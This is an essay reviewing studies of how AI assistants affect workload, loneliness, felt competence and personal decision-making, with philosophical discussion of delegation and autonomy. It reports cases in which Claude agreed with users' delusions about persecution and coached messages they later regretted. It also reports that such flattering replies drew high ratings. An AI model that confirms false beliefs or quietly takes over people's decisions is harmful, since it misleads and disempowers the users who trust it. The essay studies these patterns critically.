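Doctors with DAX Copilot felt less burdened although they saved little or no time. They may find it easier to correct a draft than to write one. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their ratings. The researchers want larger trials to confirm the results on workload and exhaustion. Doctors also said both scribes occasionally made clinically significant mistakes.

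A second randomized trial, with 66 clinicians, also found a reduction in work exhaustion, one of its two main outcomes, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*.

Results for other medical AI are less encouraging. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies and found that scribes tended to reduce mental workload, while tools for reading scans or supporting decisions had mixed effects and sometimes increased it. A plausible reason is that a scribe takes over writing the doctor would have had to do anyway, while a warning that a child may have sepsis gives her one more thing to check. However, none of the 21 studies measured the burden of checking with a validated questionnaire. Most of the scribe studies followed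 volunteers keen to try the technology, and few lasted more than three months.

The largest trial outside medicine measured time rather than stress. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms for six months. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft's Copilot in their email, documents and video meetings. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%, but just as long in meetings. The drop may have been a relief, but the trial can't show how people felt about whatever they did instead.

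They may have filled those hours with more work. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes an eight-month study of a technology company with 200 employees, where Ye observed people at work and interviewed more than 40 of them. With AI, employees took on tasks that used to be someone else's, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several jobs running at once, not necessarily because anyone had asked them to.

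Ye told Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school that she was most surprised by a contrast in how people described their work. While they were using AI, they talked about momentum and being able to do more. When they looked back over a longer period, some said they were busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. The company had no comparison group, so AI may not have caused the strain. But a company that surveyed its staff right after each task could find relief and miss the strain the same people would report at the end of the month.

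### Paying people to stop

Taking an assistant away is another way to find out what it does for its users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered deactivation experiment with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. Most used it mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

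The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and a control group of 319 to give them up for one day. If the control group had given up nothing, its members would have known they were only there for comparison, and might have answered differently or dropped out. A one-day break gives everyone a similar experience of the study and is probably too short to change much.

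A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, which showed messages sent from a phone. It couldn't detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants whether they had cheated. Of those who completed the survey at the end of two weeks, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group had fully complied.

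The table shows how the fourteen-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations, after taking account of where people started.

| | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Emotional state | Not significant | 0.08, not significant |
| Broader well-being | Not significant | 0.07, not significant |
| Feeling competent | Not significant | 0.18 |
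| Feeling autonomous | Not significant | 0.18 |

The fall in loneliness was small. People in the fourteen-day group also had more contact with others in person (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 8% described asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. About 42% noticed little or no change.

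Asking a colleague usually takes more effort than asking a chatbot, so a chatbot that answers the question does reduce decision burden. But the conversation with the colleague may have had some value besides the answer, and neither a stress questionnaire nor a withdrawal test would detect the loss of that value.

Two weeks without ChatGPT apparently didn't make these people feel noticeably worse, and they didn't spend significantly longer working. This is some evidence that ChatGPT had been sparing them only a modest amount of stress, at least among people willing to take part. But they may have got less done in the same hours, or put off unpleasant tasks until they had ChatGPT back. Seeing more of other people may also have made up for the extra trouble.

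### Feeling competent afterward

The most interesting result for judging lost capacity came two weeks after the break, when everyone was free to use AI again. People who had gone without it for fourteen days felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group. A randomly chosen person from the fourteen-day group would feel more competent than a randomly chosen person from the one-day group about 55% of the time.

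One explanation is that the two-week group gained confidence from managing without AI. They may also have kept relying on it less. They said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups didn't differ significantly. A third possibility is that keeping a difficult promise for two weeks and earning an $80 bonus made them feel more capable, regardless of what they gave up. Researchers could test this by paying another group to give up something unrelated to AI, such as chocolate.

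Another reason for caution is that the groups dropped out at different rates. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey, including about 76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the one-day group, whose bonus was only $5.71. At the lower rate, the fourteen-day group would have had about 14% fewer respondents. In the worst case, those extra respondents were the ones who felt most competent. Removing the top 14% of a bell curve lowers its average by about 0.26 standard deviations, more than the whole difference of 0.18. Such extreme selection is unlikely, especially since the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers, but a milder version could explain part of the result.

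Zhao and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, which gave p-values of 0.022 for competence and 0.050 for autonomy, where 0.05 is the usual cutoff. But the correction seems to cover only the later survey, and they had also tested both feelings during the break. By a rough calculation, counting both rounds would leave competence just under the cutoff and put autonomy above it. The result for competence is stronger, but the delay makes it puzzling, and another team should try to repeat it.

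Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that anyone's skill changed. Participants rated how capable they felt, and nobody had to write a report or check a contract alone. People who had just searched the internet also felt better able to explain topics they hadn't looked up. A hedonist can count the feeling as a gain in itself. An employer who wants to know whether the break restored anyone's skill would need to test both groups on unaided work before and after it.

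### Who would take $40 a week?

To join the experiment, people had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week. That rule kept out people who would have wanted more money, including those who couldn't do their jobs without AI and those who got the most out of it. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown whether these people would have become miserable or fallen behind at work.

A survey gives some idea of how many people this excludes. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The average user would need $124.50, but half would accept about $11. Valuations then fell slightly by July, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

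A payment of $40 a week is about $173 a month. Judging from the average and the median, roughly a fifth to a quarter of users would turn that down. The share is probably higher among people like those in the deactivation experiment, since frequent users ask for more than occasional ones.

These answers are hypothetical because nobody had to give anything up. Zhao and colleagues paid real money, which at least gave their participants a reason to answer truthfully.

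### What the price includes

Economists treat the payment people demand for giving up a product as a measure of how much it benefits them. This measure is useful for free products because sales figures don't show their value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply the average payment by the number of users and estimate that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers in early 2026.

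A high price can reflect a large benefit or dependence. The assistant raised both Ruth's and Helen's accuracy on claims from 80% to 90%, but without it Ruth would go back to 80% and Helen would drop to 70%. Suppose each percentage point is worth $10 a month to them in bonuses, and they care about nothing else.

| | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Gain compared with never having had the assistant | $100 | $100 |
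| Payment she would demand to give it up now | $100 | $200 |

The assistant has raised both women's bonuses by the same amount. Helen asks for twice as much to give up the assistant because she has become worse at working alone, and a survey would record her higher price as a larger benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate doesn't account for "digital addiction" or the loss or gain of expertise. In a case like Helen's, the estimate leaves out the harm of losing a skill and also rises because of that loss.

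This also assumes that Helen knows how much worse she has become. If she still believes she would get 80% right alone, she will ask for $100, as Ruth does, and the price will not reflect any of her lost skill.

Habit can also raise the price people put on a service. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), reports an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants reported higher well-being, used Facebook less afterward and put a lower value on it than they otherwise would have. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual measures may overstate how much people benefit.

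Researchers could likewise ask AI users, before and after a break, how much they would need to be paid to go without it. If the price dropped, the first one probably partly reflected habit, or a mistaken fear of how hard the break would be. The drop could also mean that people had recovered some skill and so had less to lose. Either way, the second price would be better informed, since people would have recently worked both with and without AI. A price that stayed high would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a very useful tool or a lasting inability to work without it.

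The price people put on giving up a product can also depend on whether others keep using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while other people kept using it. Users wanted $55 on average, but the same users would have paid an average of $24 to have all participating students at their university deactivate it together. For Instagram, users wanted an average of $47 to leave alone and would have paid $6 for everyone to leave.

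Many students used these apps partly because they were afraid of missing out. As long as others were on TikTok, leaving had a downside, even for someone who wished it didn't exist. By contrast, students still wanted to keep navigation and map apps, though they valued them less when everyone would lose them together.

AI assistants could resemble either one. If Ruth uses hers because it finds facts quickly, it is more like a map. If she uses it because her colleagues now close 60 claims a day and her manager expects the same from her, part of her price for giving it up is compensation for falling behind. She might then demand a large payment to give it up alone but be glad if the whole office did. Researchers could separate the two by offering AI users the same pair of choices.

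### Four working days without a language model

Some people already say they would lose out by refusing to use AI at work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a study of ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to go without language models for four working days. They were students and workers, including a software developer, an English teacher and a DJ. They wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterward. One graduate student said he used to think of using AI as cheating, but now thought "you're the only one losing out if you don't."

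Participants were uncomfortable, and tasks took longer than they had expected. Some postponed work until the study was over. Others lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided they didn't have to be perfect. If people in the deactivation experiment did the same, that would help explain why they didn't work longer hours.

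It is hard to say what that student lost. Her emails may have had more mistakes, but her professor could presumably still understand them. The corrections may have saved her work that needed doing, or led her to polish messages that were fine without it.

The break had benefits too. Several participants felt that work they had done alone was more their own, and some understood it better because they had followed every step. Many had been reluctant to bother other people with questions, but two who did ask found people more helpful than AI. This fits the increase in social contact that Zhao and colleagues found, although the evidence here comes from only a few people.

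All ten said that using language models had held back their skills. The developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug". But Oh and colleagues advise against treating the difficulties as a decline in skill. They argue that people had arranged their work around instant help, so removing it would cause trouble however able they were.

That is a sensible caution, but the study can't show that their skills were intact either. It didn't test performance or include a comparison group, and the researchers deliberately chose people who depended heavily on AI. Some participants may have blamed AI for ordinary gaps in their knowledge, while others may have described a real loss.

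### Missing the tool or needing it

Two participants show the difference between missing a tool and being unable to manage without it. The English teacher compared working without language models to living without a dishwasher. People without one can still wash their plates, though they may hate it. An undergraduate said that she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. If she was right, she lacked the skill to do the work herself, apparently because she had never learned it rather than because she had lost it.

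How much people complain about losing an AI assistant is a poor guide to whether it had weakened their abilities or only made their work easier. Suppose the insurance company pays randomly chosen assessors to give up the assistant for six weeks. Ruth goes back to reading whole files. She decides as many claims correctly as she did before she had the assistant, but stays late every evening and complains constantly. Helen skims the files, guesses more often and leaves on time. A survey of their complaints would suggest that Ruth was the one who depended on the assistant.

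Ruth's complaints are still good evidence about relief. If her days are much harder without the assistant, it was probably making them easier, and that is a good reason to give it back. To learn whether either woman can manage alone, the company would have to check how accurate her decisions are over the whole six weeks, since a skill that is only out of practice may return in that time.

The company should also decide when the break happens and which claims to test, because people who choose the timing themselves can avoid the work they can't do alone. The undergraduate told the researchers that she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

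## Personal decisions, where no answer key exists

An insurance company can check Ruth's and Helen's work because a claim is either valid or it isn't. But suppose each woman is offered a better job in another city, and her partner doesn't want to move. Each asks an AI assistant for advice, turns the job down and feels relieved. Nobody can mark that decision right or wrong, because two sensible people in the same position could choose differently. A wrong-advice test is also hard to run, because researchers would have to know which advice was wrong, and bad advice about a relationship could do real harm.

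An evaluator can look instead at how each woman decided. Ruth might have used the assistant to work out what she cared about, while Helen might have just followed its recommendation. The evaluator can also wait a year and ask whether they stand by their choices. Both methods are incomplete, because Helen could be happy with a careless decision and Ruth could regret a careful one.

### A week of conversations with Claude

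*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential for distortion. If Helen keeps asking the assistant what to text her partner and sends whatever it writes, the conversation has potential for what they call action distortion, even if every message says what she meant.

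To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. The rates of severe potential in the table come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study.

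| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | A user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

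The last figure for action distortion can exceed the one before it because the model also found signs of it in moderate cases.

Severe cases are rare overall, but personal conversations carry more risk than average. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

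These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". False alarms also matter more when real cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, such mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it found. The last column probably undercounts actual distortion, because the model could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation. It would miss someone who sent a message, lost a friend and never told Claude about it.

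The study doesn't measure lost capacity. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can lose a skill without being disempowered, as when someone who uses GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. Someone can also be disempowered while keeping the skill. If Helen is short of time and sends a letter the assistant wrote that misstates her views, she has acted against her values, even though she could have written a better letter herself.

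### High ratings

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

People may give a thumbs-up because they enjoy hearing that they are right. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it was most often by agreeing with what the user already believed, in some cases that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. But people may also be glad of the help, like someone who dreads writing to her ex-husband and gets a usable message in ten seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer.

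The high ratings therefore don't show that people like being harmed, but an evaluator can't use them to rule out harm, because a user who found relief and a user who was flattered into a mistake may give the same rating.

In cases where distortion had apparently happened, ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. The low ratings are partly a product of the method, since the model's classification relied partly on signs of regret, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The high ratings are more worrying, because a woman who still believes that her neighbors are spying on her, for example, has no reason to complain about an assistant that agreed with her.

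This also matters for training, because companies use people's preferences to shape how their models behave. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that could lead an assistant to give a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each. This barely changed how often the replies were disempowering. So training on such preferences might not make the problem worse, but it probably wouldn't fix it.

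### Regret and later endorsement

In about 50 of the conversations, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately. Some felt the words weren't really theirs, or wished they had trusted their own intuition.

People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study had no comparison group to show how often, so it can't establish that delegating harmed the senders. Many of these messages had also gone badly, ending in rejection or a worse argument. If the other person had replied warmly, the sender might have been delighted with the same words. Because regret depends partly on luck, it doesn't by itself show that handing over the decision was unwise.

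A lack of regret can mislead too. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it. Helen might likewise come to approve of staying where she is because it is the only life she now knows.

To reduce the influence of luck, a researcher could ask Helen whether she stands by how she made the decision, first before she knows the outcome and again a year later. Parts of the decision also have right answers. If she turned the job down because the assistant told her she would soon be promoted where she is, she can find out whether that was true. The researcher could have her write down such predictions when she decides and check them later.

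Comparing randomly chosen groups would also help. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% followed it even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse.

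People don't necessarily follow whatever an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and both groups rated the advice about equally helpful. So an immediate survey can make a conversation look worse or better than it was.

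The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless, because it had no group of people who thought about a problem alone or discussed it with a friend, as many would otherwise have done. Luettgau and colleagues also measured mood and well-being rather than how hard people found it to decide, so we can't tell whether the advice made anyone's decisions easier.

### Scoring the chatbot's replies

Finding out what people regret takes a long time, and a developer may want to know how a chatbot behaves before releasing it. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had five language models reply to what clients had said in 1,576 real mental health counseling conversations. Three clinical experts designed a scheme for scoring the replies, and graduate students in clinical programs applied it to a sample of them.

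A reply gets a higher (worse) score if it solves the client's problem for her, tells her what to do, makes assumptions about her or asks questions that leave little room for reflection. It gets a lower score if it is tentative and asks open questions. The overall score is the average of four parts, each scored from 0 to 1: encouraging dependence, badly judged empathy, response style (including how the model handles sensitive topics) and a set of five warning signs.

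For single replies, the five models averaged between 0.52 and 0.61. Claude had the lowest score:

(0.80 + 0.43 + 0.27 + 0.58) ÷ 4 = 0.52

Claude's 0.80 is for encouraging dependence, and it is almost the same as the 0.81 that Gemini and Qwen got. Claude did better overall mainly because it asked more open questions, which lowered its score for response style to 0.27.

The models usually responded with more care when a client disclosed something dangerous. But Badawi and colleagues found little sign that the models adapted to whether a client was asking for a solution. All five asked fewer open questions as longer conversations went on. The clients had been talking to a human counselor, though, so this part of the study doesn't show how people respond when a chatbot becomes more directive.

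"Cognitive atrophy" is a misleading name for what the researchers measured. They scored the models' replies, not the clients' thinking, so the results don't show that anyone reflected less, became dependent or came to harm, as the paper clearly states. In *When AI helps too much*, a post on the Vector Institute's website, Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) likewise write that they are not diagnosing users.

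It is also unclear what score a good chatbot should get. The scheme draws on kinds of therapy in which counselors help clients find their own answers, but good counselors are sometimes direct. For example, a woman who asks whether it is safe to go home to a violent husband tonight needs an answer more than an open question.

Experts can also judge the quality of the advice. In two studies reported in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit and rated it warmer and more effective. Such advice could still score poorly on Badawi and colleagues' scale if it left the client nothing to work out for herself.

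### What people want to hand over

A low score for encouraging dependence is good only if people should make these decisions themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults which tasks they would like to delegate. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and imagined an AI that could do it completely. The table shows how much of the task people wanted the AI to do in three of these areas, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

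| Area of life | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Travel had the highest average of the nine areas and mental health the lowest. People wanted to delegate less of a task if they worried that life would be less exciting or fulfilling without it. Trust in the AI was much more strongly related than this worry to how much they wanted to delegate, so they may hand over more as assistants become more reliable.

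Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say. The evidence about the final say is fairly weak, because people explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what the AI did in only 8.8% of the usable written answers. Others may have taken this for granted, since the question was about how they wanted the AI to do the task.

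The survey also let people who wanted to delegate most of a task say that the task was stressful or mentally draining. The published results leave out these answers, which would have helped show where people hope for relief.

Most of the 45 tasks were chores or projects, such as booking a flight or keeping a journal, rather than decisions about love or family. Even so, people were least willing to delegate emotional matters, yet Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for distortion in conversations about relationships. The two studies may have involved different kinds of people. Someone who would never agree to let an AI run her relationship may also still ask it to write one text message after another during a bad week.

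Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that gave people more room to describe their hopes and worries. In December 2025, an AI interviewer talked to 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, and Claude sorted their answers. For 13.5%, the main hope was help managing life, including a lighter mental burden, while 21.9% mentioned loss of autonomy as a worry. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less brainpower on clients' problems and more time on books, much as Whitehead would have advised. A lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read without it.

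Another user, in South Korea, talked to Claude instead of a friend when their friendship was under strain. The friendship ended, and the user called the decision to talk to Claude instead a stupid choice. The user regretted turning to an AI at all, so an expert who rated Claude's replies might have found nothing wrong with them.

According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, people who valued AI for learning were also more likely to worry about cognitive atrophy. They may have noticed a real loss, or people who care about learning may just think more about what could damage it.

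Worry is a poor guide to dependence. In a separate American survey by Anthropic, 56% of people were worried about becoming cognitively dependent on AI, The Decoder reports. About one in five of them said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with roughly a third of those who weren't worried. By these figures, more than half of the people who said they would struggle were not worried, so a company that asked its users only about worry would miss most of them. Struggling at first does not necessarily mean that someone has lost capacity.

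### Choosing not to choose

Most Americans want more control over AI's role in their lives, according to Pew Research Center (2025). People may still have that control when they let an assistant decide things for them. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that people can exercise their autonomy by delegating, perhaps because they are busy, expect to choose badly or don't want the responsibility. If Helen has thought about it and would rather have an expert pick her pension plan, making her pick it herself overrides a choice she has already made. Sunstein considers this paternalistic, even if the people who insist on it believe they are protecting her freedom.

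His argument works best when people know they are delegating and can change their minds. He accepts that it can be better for people to choose for themselves when they need to learn, or when whoever would choose for them is ignorant or self-interested. An assistant that gradually takes over Helen's messages to her partner is a harder case, because she may never have decided to let it.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in a 1982 essay that more choice isn't always better than less. Choosing takes time and information, and it can be distressing. It also makes people responsible for the result. If Helen's employer lets her decide whether to move instead of ordering her to, her partner can blame her rather than the employer. Dworkin thought that people want to be recognized as able to choose for themselves, and that this doesn't require giving them ever more options.

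In his later work he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept or try to change them. On this account, Helen can let someone else guide her and still be autonomous, as long as she would endorse the arrangement on reflection and nobody has manipulated her into it.

John Stuart Mill had already disagreed with this kind of view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people exercise judgment and even moral preference only by making choices, and that these powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used." Mill admitted that others might guide a person well and keep him out of harm's way, but he thought that person would still not develop a character of his own, which Mill considered an important part of happiness. He wanted people to learn from others' experience but interpret it for themselves, which is roughly how Ruth uses her assistant.

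Part of this disagreement is about facts. If people's judgment about their own lives gets worse when they don't use it, Sunstein has a reason to worry too, since he already makes an exception for learning. The fraction experiments give Mill some support, because people who had practiced without AI did better afterward. But deciding whether to marry is quite different from adding fractions, and Helen may get plenty of practice from the decisions she doesn't delegate.

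The rest of the disagreement is about what matters in a life, which no experiment can settle. Even if Helen's judgment stayed as good, Mill would see less value in a life someone else had planned for her.

### What each would accept as relief

A hedonist could call Helen's delegation relief if it made her feel better and the feeling lasted. Sunstein would also have reason to ask whether she knew what she was handing over, how good the assistant's choices were and whose interests it served. If she understood all that, could easily take the decisions back and still preferred to delegate them, her lighter decision burden would be good evidence of relief. A researcher could test that preference by occasionally asking whether she would like to make the next decision herself. People who had drifted into delegating might say yes.

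On Dworkin's account, she would also have to approve of the arrangement as a whole. A thumbs-up shows that she liked a conversation, but she may still not want to be someone who lets an assistant handle her relationship. A researcher could show her everything she had delegated over the past three months and ask whether she wanted to continue. Her approval would mean less if the assistant had flattered or misled her, so the researcher would also have to check the conversations for that.

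Mill would want more than Helen's approval, because someone who has stopped using her judgment may sincerely be content. He would look for signs that she still makes up her own mind about things that matter. A researcher could give her an unfamiliar dilemma to consider without the assistant and ask what is at stake, how the people involved are likely to react and what she would do. Raters who didn't know whether she normally used an assistant could then judge her reasoning, even though the dilemma had no right answer.

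Researchers could collect all this evidence in one experiment. They would recruit people who expect to make several big decisions over the next year, and randomly assign each person an assistant that makes recommendations, one that only asks questions, or no assistant. Everyone would have to agree not to use other chatbots for these decisions, which might be hard to enforce. The researchers would track how burdened people felt and whether they stood by their choices. At the end, everyone would work through a new dilemma alone.

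Suppose the people who got recommendations felt less burdened and stood by their choices as often as the others, but reasoned worse about the final dilemma. Sunstein and Dworkin could still call this relief if those people had known the risk and accepted it. Mill would say they had lost something important, even if none of them minded.
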